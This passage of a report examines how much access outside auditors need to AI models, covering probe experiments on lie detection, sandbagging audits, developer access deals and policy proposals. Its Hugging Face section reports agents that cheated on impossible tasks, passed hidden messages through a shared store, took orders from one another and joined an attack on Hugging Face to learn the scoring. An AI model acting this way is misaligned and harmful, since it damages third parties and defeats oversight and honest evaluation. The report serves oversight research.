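Casper, Kolt and colleagues made a broader argument for access the year before Che's preprint, based on a review of existing research. They argue that auditors who can see inside a model can calculate which changes to a prompt will help an attack, while outsiders have to guess. Such auditors can also test a model separately from the filters around it, which helps them find the cause of a failure.

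Access to internals might even provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. With prompts, the auditor can only collect examples and look for a pattern, but access to the activations could let them check for any information about the user's politics. If there were none, the model would have no basis for treating the two groups differently.

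Casper, Kolt and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, code and training data, which they call "outside-the-box" access. This matters for fine-tuning because developers may spend weeks finding settings that work, and an auditor without that information could easily run a poor test. The researchers also worry that weak audits create false confidence and that black-box audits will become the norm simply because they came first.

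Some of this depends on tools that are still unreliable. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, one team had to work out which of five models another team had trained to underperform. When it had access to the activations but was not allowed to train the models, it classified one of the five correctly. When training was allowed, it got two right. Its tools for reading activations had pointed to one of the underperforming models, but they also made harmless ones look suspicious, and the team did not trust the tools enough to rely on them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues say that access is necessary for a rigorous audit but not sufficient.

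### Trading access for data and computing power

An auditor with less access to a model might be able to compensate with more data or compute. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this on three audit tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* For each task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the target model the probe had access to, how many queries it could use and how large it was. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the output, then the activations of one layer after another, starting with the layers nearest the output. They ran each combination 64 times.

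The first task was to estimate the fairness gap of 1,650 small classifiers, meaning the difference between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs.

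In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 1,500 small classifiers, a probe given only the final prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of how much data or computing power it had. The numerical score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing.

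The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On the same scale, the first layer of activations added 0.13 on average and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. These gains did not carry over well to new kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on others, and for one kind, more access made detection slightly worse.

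These findings are evidence against a rule that auditors always need the deepest access. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that auditors need more than outputs, because some access beyond outputs was decisive in the second task and very helpful in the third.

None of the three tasks uses fine-tuning to test for dangerous capabilities. The probes read a model's activations without changing the model, and Goyal and colleagues leave access to weights for future work. Their finding that extra layers add little to lie detection therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning would add little to a test of biology knowledge.

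Che's experiments suggest that extra computing power is a poor substitute for fine-tuning access when testers try to recover unlearned knowledge. The automated prompt searches used far more computing power than fine-tuning did and usually recovered far less. A much larger search might do better, but nobody has yet measured how much prompting it would take to match a short fine-tuning run on a frontier model.

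## What access evaluators get and how the paper has been received

An outside evaluator would need a developer's help to make that measurement, and developers have mostly offered less access than it requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers share more, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence what the assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

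### What developers have provided

The simplest arrangement lets evaluators prompt a model before its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety lab, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They add that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Evaluators would also need time to fine-tune a model, since they have to find data and settings that suit it.

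Some evaluators can also read a model's raw reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, had this access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company also shared a wide range of confidential information. Reasoning text can help an evaluator tell a refusal from an inability. It probably helps less with unlearning, because a model that can't access a piece of knowledge can't write about it.

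METR's summary of what the companies provided doesn't mention fine-tuning or weights. But METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission, which depends on monitoring and security as well as the models' abilities. The companies could redact confidential details from the public report but had no right to approve it, and any of them could have dropped out partway through without METR revealing it. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected these terms and some of its judgement calls.

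Anthropic has since promised evaluators much more. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced that staff from the consultancy Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access "comparable to an employee's". A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had started to receive similar access. According to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood" with employee-level access* (2026), the team has six researchers. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams.

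Employee-like access could include fine-tuning but doesn't guarantee it, because the evaluator's access depends on what the company's own staff can do. If a developer's safety team never fine-tunes models to look for hidden knowledge, an embedded evaluator may have no easy way to do so either. Anthropic wrote in September that no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should have.

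Deeper access also doesn't guarantee that the public sees more of the evidence. Under the October terms that Syzov describes, Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. Anthropic had wider powers over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and could redact any non-public information. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers.

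An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had the opposite problem. It drew only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. Someone who fine-tuned a closed model might be closer to METR's position in November, able to announce a worrying result but not to publish the details other researchers would need to check it.

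### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit specified weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work in isolation. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the required way, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, which about 1,200 agents eventually used. Around 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly in the hope of learning how the test's automatic scoring worked.

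These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Goyal and colleagues call theirs the only external investigation, although OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

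The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test's design contributed. The agreement left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training.

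OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, which they estimated covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the main week. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The three investigators could not read all the material themselves, so they used about $400,000 of free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it. OpenAI turned off the model's cybersecurity filters for this work and, for some of it, supplied a version without the usual guardrails. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

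The other 95% or so were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. The investigators could not prompt this model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Employee-like access would therefore not have let the investigators prompt it.

Fine-tuning access would have done little to answer the seven questions. Most of them concern what the agents did and how they reasoned, and the transcripts are much more direct evidence of that. A fine-tuned copy is an altered model, so its behaviour wouldn't establish why the original acted as it did in July. Che's tampering attacks are also designed to reveal abilities that a model isn't showing. These agents had already shown considerable ability, and they went ahead with their attack even though they recognised that it was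 unethical and outside their task. Fine-tuning might have revealed further abilities, which would help someone decide whether to keep the model but wouldn't explain the incident.

It could have helped more with the questions that the agreement left out. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another so readily. To test this, an investigator could take a snapshot of the model from before that training, train one copy with the collaboration material and another without it, and put both in a similar situation. An investigator could also test a proposed fix by measuring how much further training it takes to bring the behaviour back. Both experiments need more than a fine-tuning interface, because someone has to supply the right snapshot or the original training data.

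Shortly before this investigation began, METR published a list of what such an investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside researchers to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also asked for full transcripts, staff interviews and automated searches of the training data. For the most thorough inquiries, it suggested removing parts of the training data to see what changes, which resembles the collaboration experiment above. The Decoder's account of the list does not include fine-tuning to uncover hidden abilities. The investigators received transcripts and interviews, but they lacked even ordinary prompt access to the main model, so they could not replay the scenario with easier tasks or more harmful targets.

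### Rules and proposals

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, several times what evaluators got with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code is much vaguer about access. Appropriate access may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", and the Code doesn't specify what these terms mean in practice. The table gives the interpretation Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose.

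| Wording in the Code | Access to the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| "Best practice" | Black-box | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| "The state of the art" | Grey-box, a category that includes fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | A significant jump in capabilities |
| "More innovative" | White-box, which adds full access to activations and a free choice of training objective | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

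On this reading, evaluators of a much more capable new model should be able to run Che's fine-tuning attacks, which train on chosen text and need no special training objective. But a developer could point out that "best practice" is also on the list, and let evaluators only prompt the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues say they believe their levels match the Code's wording, and expect that the standards may change.

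They also mention a much less demanding form of openness, in which a developer discloses whether it ran its own evaluations on fine-tuned versions of the model. Outsiders would then know whether a low published score came from a serious attempt to recover hidden knowledge or only from a set of prompts.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, since a model that the company only uses internally can still cause harm. They think auditors should see model internals, but also training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They define four levels of assurance and recommend the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI in general. They say the leading companies should soon move up to the next level, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what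 the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technical or organisational means to do this.

US law requires less. Goyal and colleagues note that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would set audit requirements for frontier developers.

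In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged every frontier company to give evaluators embedded in its laboratories ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. The evaluators would check safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. In the essay's second part, published that November, he outlined legislation that would include outside testing and embedded evaluators. Evaluators who see a model during training could also prompt its earlier snapshots.

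In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR could not do this job because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, it shares a research centre with employees of AI labs, and it has too few people. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. The terms announced a month later address part of this criticism, since Anthropic gave up its veto and METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. They don't address the last objection, because METR has access only by Anthropic's choice, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

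### How other researchers have used the paper

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues cite Che and colleagues mostly for the claim that access to a model's internals reveals things that prompts don't. They also drew on the paper for their list of access methods. At their strongest, they say that white-box attacks can uncover dangerous capabilities "entirely missed" by prompting. This is nearly true of Che's best representation rerouting model, but less so of the Erasure of Language Memory model, where prompts recovered 14 of the 46 points lost.

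Oddly, when Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues discuss fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data, they cite two other papers instead of Che's. Che's paper would have helped them most here, because fine-tuning produced its most striking results. It would also have given them a reason to be cautious about their claim that fine-tuning gives "a more reliable upper-bound" on capabilities, because a prompt attack did better on some of the models Che tested.

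Goyal and colleagues do not cite Che's paper, although they cite the 2024 paper on black-box audits and the one by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues. Their experiments involved no tampering, so the omission isn't surprising. In their summary, Brundage and colleagues argue by analogy with other industries, where companies routinely show confidential information to financial auditors and product-testing laboratories. People can therefore conclude that auditors need deeper access without relying on Che's experiments.

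Some of the support for tampering tests and deeper access comes from people close to the paper. Stephen Casper, one of its two lead authors, was also the first author of the 2024 paper on black-box audits and the 2026 paper on managing the risks of open-weight models. He also co-authored both January 2026 papers on access and auditing, though *Frontier AI Auditing* has more than forty authors and, according to its title page, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim. Counting these papers as separate endorsements would overestimate how many independent researchers the tampering experiments have persuaded, though the overlap is no reason to doubt the arguments.

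Publication in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* gives the experiments some outside support. The journal's reviewers judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some readers would be interested, but they need not find the work important. Acceptance is therefore little evidence for the policy conclusions that others have drawn from the paper.

Che and colleagues hoped that evaluators would use tampering to assess important models before deployment. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did this for an open-weight model. METR's 2026 assessments of closed models examined agents acting without permission, the causes of an incident and the speed of AI research. None set out to recover knowledge that a developer had tried to remove. SecureBio, which helped test gpt-oss and now also works with Anthropic as an evaluator, may be better placed to try this.
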